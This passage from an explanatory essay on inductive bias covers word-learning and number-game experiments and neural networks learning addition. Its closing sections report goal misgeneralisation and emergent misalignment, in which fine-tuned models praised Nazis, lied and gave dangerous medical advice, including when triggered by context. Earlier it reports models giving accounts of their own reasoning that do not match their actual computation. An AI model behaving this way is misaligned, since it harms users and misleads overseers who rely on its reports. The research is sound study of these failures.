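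So a network that fits its examples with the smallest possible weights implements something close to the simplest program that fits them. But real training may not reach that minimum. Musat also reports that the usual ways of choosing weights at random probably do not reproduce Solomonoff's preferences. Since the formula becomes accurate only as K(f) grows, it cannot rank two short rules such as plus and quus.

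The type of network affects what counts as simple, as the programming language does in Solomonoff's theory. Musat describes a 2025 result by Mingard and colleagues for networks with only two layers and weights restricted to three values. For these networks, a rule's simplicity depends on its length when written as a list of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D". The rule that an even number of ten switches are on is simple for a looped network, because a short program can count the switches. It is very complicated for a two-layer network because the list needs 512 entries, one for each combination that qualifies.

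*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum description length to predict when a network will switch from a simple rule to a better one. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, and an exact rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example on average. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter total description for up to about 3,500 examples, and the exact rule does after that. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on partly artificial data moved from simple features to complex ones in the same order as an ideal compressor.

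This account also predicts when more data will make no difference. If every training sum uses numbers below 57, plus and quus both fit all the answers, so more of these sums will never favor one over the other. Whether a network trained on them answers "125" to 68 + 57 depends on which of the functions that fit is simplest for that network, and this may be neither plus nor quus.

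## Experiments on how people extend words, numbers and curves

Psychologists can study people's inductive bias by giving them a few examples of a new word or rule and asking how it applies to new cases. If most people give the same answers, they probably share a bias that favours those answers over others the examples allow.

### One Dalmatian or three

A child who hears someone call a passing Dalmatian a "dog" could take the word to mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals or all spotted things. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, add a possibility like those Goodman described, in which the word covers dogs if first observed before next Monday, and cats otherwise. They wanted to know how people choose among the more sensible meanings, and whether further examples affect the choice even when they don't rule out any of those meanings.

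In their first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke a different language, find the objects he wanted. The students saw one or three pictures with a made-up name such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. If they had seen a Dalmatian, for example, the 24 pictures included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds and four other animals. Other trials used green peppers and yellow trucks in the same way.

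Xu and Tenenbaum then used toys to test two groups of 36 children aged three and four. The second experiment with children used terriers instead of Dalmatians. In it, the experimenter named a single toy three times, so that children who saw one toy heard the word as often as children who saw three. The table gives the percentage of available items that people chose, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

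| Learners and examples | Same narrow kind (other Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of the same narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of the same narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", adults usually extended the word to other dogs, but after seeing three they rarely did. Three Dalmatians are consistent with the meaning "dog", but if "fep" meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence, as Xu and Tenenbaum put it, that all three examples were Dalmatians. When the three examples were dogs of different breeds, adults chose 91% of the other dogs and hardly any other animals. When the examples were a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they chose most of the other animals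 too.

Children were much less willing than adults to extend a word from one dog to dogs in general. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learnt from experience that new names usually apply at this middle level. If so, the bias that leads adults to extend a new word beyond its past uses comes partly from how other words have been used.

John Spencer and colleagues disputed this explanation in 2011. When they showed the three pictures one at a time instead of side by side, the effect disappeared or even reversed. They argued that people compare pictures shown together, which makes the shared features easier to remember. On this account, people can take the word more narrowly without sensing a coincidence.

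Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each and reproduced both sets of results. The timing of the pictures made no reliable difference, but the order of the examples did. When participants saw the single example before the three, the effect was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, even when the pictures came one at a time. When they saw it after the three, there was no effect, or a slight reversal when the pictures came one at a time.

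Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers treated the next one as a fourth example and so took the word narrowly. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that the same thing happened when the single pepper had a different made-up name, though participants may not have paid much attention to the names. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) had largely avoided the problem of order by giving different conditions to different people. They tested 511 participants and found the original effect whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time. The effect is therefore well supported, but researchers have continued to dispute what produces it, and Jenkins, Penny and colleagues (2021) compared rival models in *Learning words in space and time*.

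### The number game

The idea of a suspicious coincidence can be made exact when the examples are numbers. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a short computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. He showed them one or more numbers that the program accepted and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

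After seeing only the number 16, participants were unsure about most other numbers. They thought the program was a little more likely to accept 8 than 9, and 17 than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that it accepted only powers of two, although the examples also fit "even numbers". After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they settled on multiples of ten, although multiples of five would also fit. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they expected the program to accept numbers close to the examples. They thought it would probably reject anything more than two or three below 16 or above 23.

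Tenenbaum explains these judgements partly by the size principle, which favours the smallest set that contains all the examples. Suppose the examples come at random from the numbers that the program accepts. If it accepts K numbers, each of them has a chance of 1/K of being the next example, so any particular series of n examples has a chance of (1/K)ⁿ. There are six powers of two up to 100 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. The chance of getting 16, 8, 2 and 64 is therefore

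(1/6)⁴ = 1/1,296 if the rule is "powers of two"
(1/50)⁴ = 1/6,250,000 if the rule is "even numbers"

and the ratio between them is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

This ratio measures how strongly the examples favour powers of two, apart from any preference the learner already had. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies it by the odds she gave the two hypotheses beforehand. If she had thought "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two", she would still favour powers of two by about 480 to 1. After the number 16 alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1, so her earlier preferences matter much more.

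But the size principle cannot explain the whole result. Tenenbaum mentions another rule that fits the examples, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which covers only the four numbers that participants saw (2, 8, 16 and 64). Because it covers fewer numbers than "all powers of two", the size principle favours it by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Participants ignored it, so they must have found it very implausible from the start. Tenenbaum's model excludes the rule, because its hypotheses include only ranges of consecutive numbers and familiar mathematical properties such as being odd, square or prime.

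Xu and Tenenbaum argue more generally that if a learner thought every set of objects equally likely to be what a word covers, the size principle would always lead her to the set containing only the examples, and she would never apply the word to anything new. People can learn a word from three examples only because they disregard nearly all of its possible meanings before they see the examples.

The size principle doesn't help to choose between plus and quus either. It compares how many different examples each rule could have produced, but once someone has asked for 55 + 55, both rules allow only the answer 110.

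The reasoning also depends on where the examples come from. Three Dalmatians suggest a narrow meaning much more strongly if they were chosen to illustrate the word by someone who knows it than if they were chosen by someone who doesn't. In another 2007 paper, Xu and Tenenbaum reported that people do take a word more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher provides the examples. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the test in five experiments and found the same effect, though smaller. Two learners with the same examples and the same preferences may therefore extend the word differently if their beliefs about the teacher differ.

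The number game also shows why a shared answer can be wrong. Suppose the program accepted every power of two except 32. Participants who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 would still have agreed that it accepted 32, and they would all have been wrong. Their agreement is good evidence that they share a bias, but the program determines whether they are right. No such program determines the correct use of an ordinary word.

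### The same game with language models

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to several language models and compared their answers with an existing collection of human answers. The collection covers 255 sets of one to four examples, and at least nine people judged each number. The main model, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered yes or no for every number from 1 to 100, ten times for each set.

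People and o1-mini differed most clearly when they had only one example. Given 15, people also accepted some nearby numbers and some other multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. With more examples, o1-mini began to find rules. Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far each set of answers was from the predictions of a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average distance was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini, but with four examples the two were about equally close.

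They then changed the Bayesian model to see which version best matched each kind of learner. A version with no prior preferences, which picks the smallest hypothesis that contains the examples, matched o1-mini best and people worst. This helps to explain why o1-mini did not go beyond a single example, since the smallest set that contains 15 is the set with only 15. When it did go further, it relied on mathematical rules and showed little of the human tendency to accept nearby numbers.

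Some of this contrast may come from how the answers were averaged. The human figures combine the judgements of different people, while the figures for o1-mini combine repeated answers from one model. If each person drew a sharp boundary around 15, but in a different place, the average would still fall away gradually. The models also date from around 2024 and are much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model gave less systematic answers than o1-mini, so the bias varies between models, and current models may generalise from a single example quite differently.

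### Curves and chains of learners

Psychologists have also studied how people extend a relationship between two quantities. In a typical task, a participant sees a bar of a certain width, guesses the height of a second bar that goes with it, and then sees the correct height. After some practice, the participant guesses heights for new widths without feedback. People guess as if a continuous curve connected the cases they have seen, and they tend to extend it beyond the practised range as a roughly straight line. Their first guesses usually fit a rising line, with wider bars matched to taller ones, and they learn this relationship with the least practice.

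A bias that makes only a small difference to one learner may have a large effect if people learn from one another. In iterated learning, each person learns from examples that an earlier learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Biases in learning shape what these chains end up transmitting (*Iterated Learning*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a version of this for ideal learners who follow Bayes' rule.

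Suppose that all the learners start with the same prior probabilities, p(h), for the hypotheses. Each learner sees some data d, adopts a hypothesis h with probability p(h|d), and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Now suppose that at some point in the chain, the chance that a learner holds each hypothesis equals its prior probability. The data she produces then have their prior probabilities too, p(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h is

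Σ p(h|d) p(d) = p(h),

where the sum is over all the data she might see. Once the chain has reached the prior probabilities, it therefore stays there. Under fairly general conditions, it also gets there from any starting point, so in the long run the original examples make no difference at all. The result depends on learners who adopt hypotheses in proportion to their probability. If they always chose the most probable one, for instance, the outcome could depend on other things besides the prior.

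Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction in 2007 on 288 students, using the task with the bars. They arranged the students in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain practised on 50 examples and then answered 50 test questions without feedback, and those answers became the examples for the second student. The students did not know that others would learn from their answers. Eight chains began with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with widths and heights paired at random.

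Of the 32 chains, 28 arrived at a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the end. Falling lines also appeared for a while in several of the other chains, which suggests that people find them fairly natural, though less so than rising lines.

In most of the chains that began with a falling line, the last students gave answers that contradicted nearly all the original examples. Yet each student had tried to follow the examples in front of them, and neighbouring students came to agree closely. They agreed because a bias they shared had gradually replaced the rule. The last students were wrong by the standard of the first student's examples, but they did well by the standard of the examples they were shown themselves. The experiment measures how far they had moved from each standard, but not which one a community ought to use.

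Kalish and his co-authors suggest that languages and social customs also adapt to the people who learn them. This would help explain how children learn words from so few examples. Many generations of learners have already used the words, and the meanings that survived may be the ones people find easiest to learn.

### Hidden disagreement

These experiments use made-up words and neat categories, so they may exaggerate how much speakers agree about the words they really use. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and that they disagree more about unusual shapes than about typical ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern with other words. Many explain it by prototypes, sets of features that make some members of a category more typical than others. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding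 of Even a Simple Concept* gives the example of a blackbird, which is closer to the prototype of a bird than a penguin is.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many different concepts people attach to the same word. They recruited 1,799 Americans and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each participant saw 36 pairs of animals or politicians and said which member of each pair was more like a third, which stayed the same throughout. For example, they might say whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Every question came up twice, and participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing.

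The researchers then grouped participants who gave similar answers. Their statistical method kept the number of groups small, adding more only if that explained the answers better after allowing for people's own inconsistency. To estimate how many groups they had missed, they used a formula from ecology that estimates the number of species in an area from a sample. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

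Marti and colleagues also report that reliability between people averages 50%, and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical judgement. The figure is hard to interpret. If a fraction p of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least a half. The reported reliability falls as low as 33% for some concepts, so it can't be a simple rate of agreement. The estimate of ten to thirty variants does not depend on this figure.

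Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would share their answer, and usually guessed too high. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, had already argued that people do not realise how often others' concepts differ from their own. In a second experiment, participants judged whether descriptions applied to each animal or politician. According to Medical Xpress (2023), most people agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

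Two people can disagree in this way about whether seals are graceful, or whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, and still apply "seal" and "penguin" to exactly the same animals. The results show that people associate different things with a word. These differences may well lead them to extend the word differently in unusual cases, but the experiments did not ask participants to decide whether new animals were penguins.

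Courts often decide what a word applies to by appealing to its ordinary meaning. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled on this basis that a tomato counts as a vegetable for tax purposes. Judges now look for ordinary meaning in dictionaries and, increasingly, in corpora, which are large searchable collections of texts. A corpus is the nearest thing we have to a written record of past use, so we can check whether people's judgements about new cases follow from it.

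In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) had some participants judge directly whether various things were vehicles, while others worked from a dictionary definition or from data about how people use the word. The three methods gave systematically different answers. Participants given a definition tended to read the word broadly, while those given usage data tended to favour typical examples. For instance, a canoe is a vehicle if the definition covers anything that carries people, but a judge who finds mostly cars and trucks in a corpus may conclude that it is not. The participants included 98 American judges and 230 law students, whose answers followed much the same pattern as everyone else's.

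What Tobia calls the Nonappearance Fallacy is the common mistake of inferring that a word does not cover something because a corpus contains no example of that use. People readily apply words to things that even a very large corpus never mentions. We should expect this if they extend words by a bias that the record of past use does not contain. But their judgements do not settle every legal question. Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park may have meant everything that people would call a vehicle if asked, or only the sort of thing that usually comes to mind. Tobia argues that choosing between these criteria is a legal and philosophical problem, which better measurements of how people use the word may not solve.

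## Experiments on whether neural networks learn addition

Addition has an agreed answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added. By contrast, judges can disagree about whether a canoe is a vehicle, so an experiment on that word can show how people extend it but not who is right. With addition, researchers can also train a neural network only on short numbers and test it on longer ones, to see whether it adds them or does something else that fits its examples.

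Adding longer numbers does not require a new rule. Someone who adds column by column combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 in each column, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A modest set of short sums can include them all, and a 35-digit sum adds no new ones. Computer scientists call it length generalisation when a system succeeds on inputs longer than any in its training examples.

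### From short sums to longer ones

Barman and colleagues trained several small and mid-sized language models on 50,000 sums per run. The longest numbers in training had 6 digits for the smallest models and 30 for the largest. The researchers tested each model on 2,000 new sums within the training lengths, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

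| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Within trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, extra number code | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, extra number code | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
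| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra number code | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

One method gives the network a numerical code for each number along with its digits, and training encourages the network to track things such as carries. Another method marks each digit's column, but doesn't show how to add the column or what to do with a carry. Both methods help, but accuracy still falls steeply by the time sums are four digits longer than the longest in training.

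The models had all been trained on large amounts of text already, probably including some sums, so the researchers controlled only the last stage of training. Other experiments with different methods found the same pattern. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, trained a small set of additional weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B on sums of up to 12 digits. The model then got 91.5% right at those lengths, 13% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30.

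*Rational Transductors* (2026) compares two small networks trained to add numbers of 10 to 40 digits. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got no 100-digit sums right. The other network had an added component that could pass a state, such as "carry 1", from one digit to the next, and it learned the exact procedure for addition. Both networks were trained on the same examples, so the difference came from the inductive bias their designers had built in. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that it remains difficult to make transformers in general work reliably on inputs much longer than their training examples, even with careful tuning.

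### Another rule or too little capacity

A network that fails on long sums may have learned a rule other than addition, or it may have learned addition but lack the capacity to carry it out on long numbers. This is the error problem again, since the same wrong answers could be mistakes in adding or correct values of some other function.

Barman and colleagues argue that if a model had learned the rule, its accuracy would fall gradually as numbers got longer, rather than collapse. A rough calculation supports them, suggesting that random slips don't explain the errors. If Lucie-7B's few errors within the trained lengths were slips equally likely in any column, it would still get 97% or 98% of 34-digit sums right. It got about 2% of 33- or 34-digit sums right.

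However, some limits on capacity would produce a sudden collapse. A network that was never trained on numbers with a 31st digit may be unable to tell which column that digit belongs to, and then it cannot line up the numbers, however well it adds. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers struggle to extend even binary addition to longer numbers without explicit hints about position. The result for Qwen3-0.6B fits this explanation, because marking the positions raised its accuracy on the longest sums from 0 to 34.2% without teaching it anything about carrying. This suggests that some of its failures came more from difficulty tracking the positions of digits than from difficulty adding.

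Heil and Martin made a similar distinction about people, between mastering addition and being able to take in the numbers. We can test this in a person by providing pencil and paper. The test is less clean for these networks because the marks were there throughout training, so they may have changed what the network learned as well as removing an obstacle to using it. Barman and colleagues describe the marks as an inductive bias that is mostly responsible for the result, and acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the ability to represent longer numbers from the ability to add them.

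Researchers found that a model can contain the right information and still fail to add correctly. They trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of a sum from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary training, the classifier was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With an extra number code, it was right 84.8% of the time, but this version of the model got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

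Which sums a model gets wrong can also help separate the two explanations. If a model knows the rule but lacks the capacity to apply it reliably, sums that need more carrying should be harder. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports almost the opposite for three versions of a language model. The models got 96.8% to 100% right when a carry had to pass through every digit, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits merely looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries. This is hard to explain as a lack of capacity, and it suggests that the models were partly responding to how the digits looked.

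*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) takes the stricter view that any such error shows that a model lacks the rule. On this view, a child who understands addition does not occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2, and a model that does so has failed to understand addition completely. This standard is reasonable for 2 + 2, but applied generally it would exclude people too. Someone who gets each column right 99% of the time will get only about 70% of 35-digit sums right (0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70), yet we would still say that she can add. The kind of errors a model makes is therefore better evidence than their number.

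### Giving the model the rule

Barman and colleagues also tried stating the rule in the prompt. At each step, the model had to add the carry to the last digits of the two numbers, write down the last digit of the result, keep the new carry, and remove the digits it had used. It had to repeat this until no digits were left. They asked the model to show every step and the final answer, and used 100 addition problems at each length.

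Qwen3-32B did best on long numbers, but its accuracy fell from 90% with 5-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0. Qwen3-32B's answers alone are almost consistent with using a correct method and making occasional mistakes. If it has a 90% chance of adding five columns correctly, it should have a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of adding 35 correctly.

The record of its steps rules this out. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct execution of the rule, and an appendix reports that even a more lenient check found no correct execution. Over sums of all lengths, the model removed the used digits correctly almost every time, but its new carry was right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a 0 to the result at every step. Those steps lead to 100,000, but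 the model gave the correct answer, 96,460.

So the model must have reached most of its correct answers by some method other than the one it wrote down. The stated rule still helped Qwen3-32B, which without it got 26% of the 35-digit sums right when it answered directly and 14% when asked to calculate step by step. Most of the other models did worse with the rule. The researchers had also switched off the longer reasoning that the Qwen3 models can do before answering, so the experiment does not show how well these models could follow a rule at their best.

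This result is a practical counterpart to Wittgenstein's point that stating a rule does not settle how someone will apply it. It does not support the sceptic's further claim that nothing settles how they ought to apply it, because the prompt gave a definite procedure and the researchers could check each step against it.

### Leading models on long sums

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. On 31 October, Mohsenvand (2026, *Sketchpad*) compared ten language models on sums of up to 1,000 digits, with 20 sums at each length. The three leading commercial models reasoned in text before answering, apparently without a calculator or other tools.

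| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Eight of Gemini 4 Argon's eleven failures at 1,000 digits happened because it reached the limit on reply length, which is plainly a limit on capacity. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished their wrong answers well within the length limit. These answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit looks like an ordinary slip. Hundreds of wrong digits may also come from one slip, such as leaving out a digit and shifting everything after it, though the comparison does not establish this.

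These results rule out the general claim that language models cannot add numbers much longer than people normally write. They don't show that the models extended addition from short examples, because the companies do not publish the sums in their training data, and some of those sums may have been very long. Reasoning in text also changes the task, because a model can break a 100-digit sum into many short steps similar to ones common in its training data, much as a person does on paper. The collapse in the smaller models is therefore best taken as a result about networks that learn from a controlled range of lengths and have to answer without writing out the steps.

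The number of tests also limits what we can conclude. A model that failed on one 100-digit sum in ten would still have about a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests.

### How networks add

Researchers can also look inside a network to see how it gets its answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much this changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to carry out each arithmetic operation.

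Most of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others depend on, for example, whether a number is even or falls within a certain range. The answer 158 becomes the most likely output because each neuron that applies adds a little support for it, though none produces it alone. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems those neurons applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

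Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a general algorithm and memorised answers. But the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single unit, so they had no separate digits to add in columns. The researchers say a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Like Qwen3-32B's written steps, this description did not match the process that produced the answer.

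The component that combines 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, it helped predict an observation's end time from its start time and the length of earlier observations. A network built from heuristics can therefore use them in situations very unlike textbook exercises, even if they do not amount to one general procedure for adding.

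Some smaller networks do learn a compact general method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. The network treated numbers as angles and combined them by rotation. The task used 113 numbers, so a computer can check all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nikankin and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether findings from such specialised networks extend to large language models.

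In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) explained how a small transformer does ordinary addition by handling the digits in parallel, and identified a rare kind of sum on which it did badly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later reported a model for n-digit addition that they had fully verified, including the rare cases. Their work shows that explaining a model's method can help researchers find sums that a random test would probably miss.

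### Whether the mechanism answers "plus or quus"

Examining a network's mechanism can add to what we learn from test results, and the clearest example is an addition network that nobody trained. Rivadeneira Quintero had an AI agent write new components directly into two small language models. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten attempts the resulting network correctly answered every test sum of up to 30 digits, with 100 sums at each length. These results suggest that the networks compute plus.

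The agent's own reports show that the networks do not always add correctly. A column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives, so in 555,555 + 444,445 a carry from the last column passes through the other five. The networks can fail when a run of five to eight columns each add up to 9, with the length depending on the attempt. The tests were unlikely to reveal this, because with random digits any particular five neighbouring columns all add up to 9 only once in 100,000 sums. These networks agree with addition on the whole test but can differ from it on other sums, as quus does. We can use our knowledge of how they work to decide where to look for these differences.

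Mohsenvand shows that testing a finite number of cases can sometimes establish that a system adds numbers of every length correctly. In his system, a small language model receives one column at a time, as a picture of the carry and the two digits. It outputs the result for that column, and an ordinary computer program records the result and moves to the next column. The carry can be blank or 1, and each of the two digit cells can be blank or contain any of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. The model gets all of them right. Since the model receives nothing else at each step, Mohsenvand could prove that the system will add numbers of any length correctly, provided the program works correctly.

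He also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee if each step can depend on the steps before it, as it does when a model reasons in text. For any finite set of tests, he showed how to build a network that passes them all but makes a mistake on some longer problem. The network combines a correct table of steps with an extra component whose influence grows with the length of the text until it changes the answer. This is a version of quus that a neural network could implement. Whatever maximum length the tests cover, a network of this kind could pass them all, but someone who examined its weights could find the extra component.

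The mechanism can therefore settle much about what a network will do that the examples leave open. The proof for Mohsenvand's system even makes precise the hope behind Warren's composite dispositions, that a finite number of small steps could determine an answer for every sum. But the guarantee holds only while the computer works as specified. As with Stabler's wire, the specification is the right one because of what the designer intended, so the system relies on a person who already means addition.

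The mechanism also does not solve the error problem. When one of the agent's networks gives a wrong answer after a run of columns that each add up to 9, we call it a mistake because the agent's task was to write addition into the network. The weights could be the same if the task had been to write the function they actually compute.

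## Experiments with training examples that fit more than one lesson

Researchers can run the same kind of test on much broader behaviour than addition, such as how a chatbot answers questions. The examples may then fit many lessons that nobody listed in advance, and the test shows only which of those lessons the system's later behaviour fits.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The networks did about equally well on held-out data, new cases drawn in the same way as the training examples. But they performed differently from one another on stress tests, which change the cases in some way that matters in practice. This happened in every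 area the team studied, including medical imaging, language and health records.

They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The important evidence for this is that the networks differed from one another. If all of them had got worse by the same amount, the training data might have been misleading. For example, one earlier system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped with the training images, so any network that did as well as possible on those images would have used them. In an underspecified case, a network with a better rule would have scored just as well in training, but nothing in the procedure favoured it. Two networks of the same type, trained on the same examples, can therefore have different inductive biases by chance.

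### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin on the way. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

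An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the success rate means little without a control. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the first agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues found that separating the two goals, by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But a similar agent, which had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training. How much the examples must separate the two goals therefore depends on the task.

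Moving the coin still leaves more than one candidate goal. The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the tall wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to separate these two, and the results favoured going right.

In another maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. The training levels fit both a task about lines and a task about yellow things, so the result measures a bias towards colour over shape.

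### Insecure code and its controls

Language models can take much broader lessons from their examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of programming tasks. In each example, the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not asked for, without any warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for this spread from one narrow kind of bad conduct to broader and worse conduct. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter coding model called Qwen2.5-Coder.

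The examples fit the lesson "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the user without saying so" and "behave badly in general". Two control datasets help show why the model learned a broad lesson. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model misbehave on the standard questions.

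The teaching control is more informative because the assistant's answers were the same as in the original data. The insecure code alone cannot explain the broad effect, since the same code had no such effect when users had asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for flawed code explains the answer without assuming that the assistant has bad intentions.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that this control had not completely removed the broad lesson. They put the standard questions inside a message about preparing material for a class, which resembled the training requests. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so without the message. Models trained on secure code hardly ever gave such answers in either case. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect, with a rate of 0.3%. In GPT-4.1,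 the stated purpose had limited the lesson to certain contexts, and the original test could not detect this because it didn't include them.

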